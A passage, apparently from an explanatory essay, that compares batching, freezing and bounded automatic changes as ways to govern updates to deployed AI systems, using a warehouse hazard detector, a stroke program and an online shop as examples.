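| Batch | People can test changes together and prepare users | Useful fixes have to wait | Serious harm and changing conditions |
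| Change within limits | Fast | A poor test or limit can let many bad changes through | Harm that is small, easy to measure and reversible |

Freezing a system still carries risk because the world around it changes. A new type of scanner could make a frozen stroke program less accurate without anyone touching the program. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, never updating did much worse than the stricter rule when proposals rose and fell, and much better when conditions kept shifting. A team that freezes a system therefore still has to measure its performance and decide in advance what result would lead the team to reconsider.

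If the warehouse combines ten changes into a batch, the verifiers can test them in one attempt instead of ten, and the test will also cover how the changes affect one another. But if the batch fails, someone has to find out why. Repeatedly testing half of the remaining suspect changes could isolate a single bad one in about four more rounds, though this may not work if a combination of changes caused the failure, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. An urgent safety fix shouldn't have to wait for the next batch.

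Allowing change within limits works best when a test can detect harm quickly and cheaply. An online shop could let software reorder its product recommendations every hour, because a bad ranking loses only a few sales and is easy to reverse. Allowing such changes is a poor choice for systems whose failures are rare but severe, since hundreds of updates could be made before the first failure appeared.

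One system can use all three. At the warehouse, the supervisor can adjust the light limit under D15, and the company freezes the detector at version 4.1 between releases. When the supplier offers to install a retrained detector automatically every month, the head of safety declines. The warehouse has no quick way to measure how many people a new detector would miss, and the verifiers couldn't finish a 17-day test every month and still do their other work. She asks the supplier to send two releases a year instead, and the company will treat each one as a proposed change to the baseline in force at the time.
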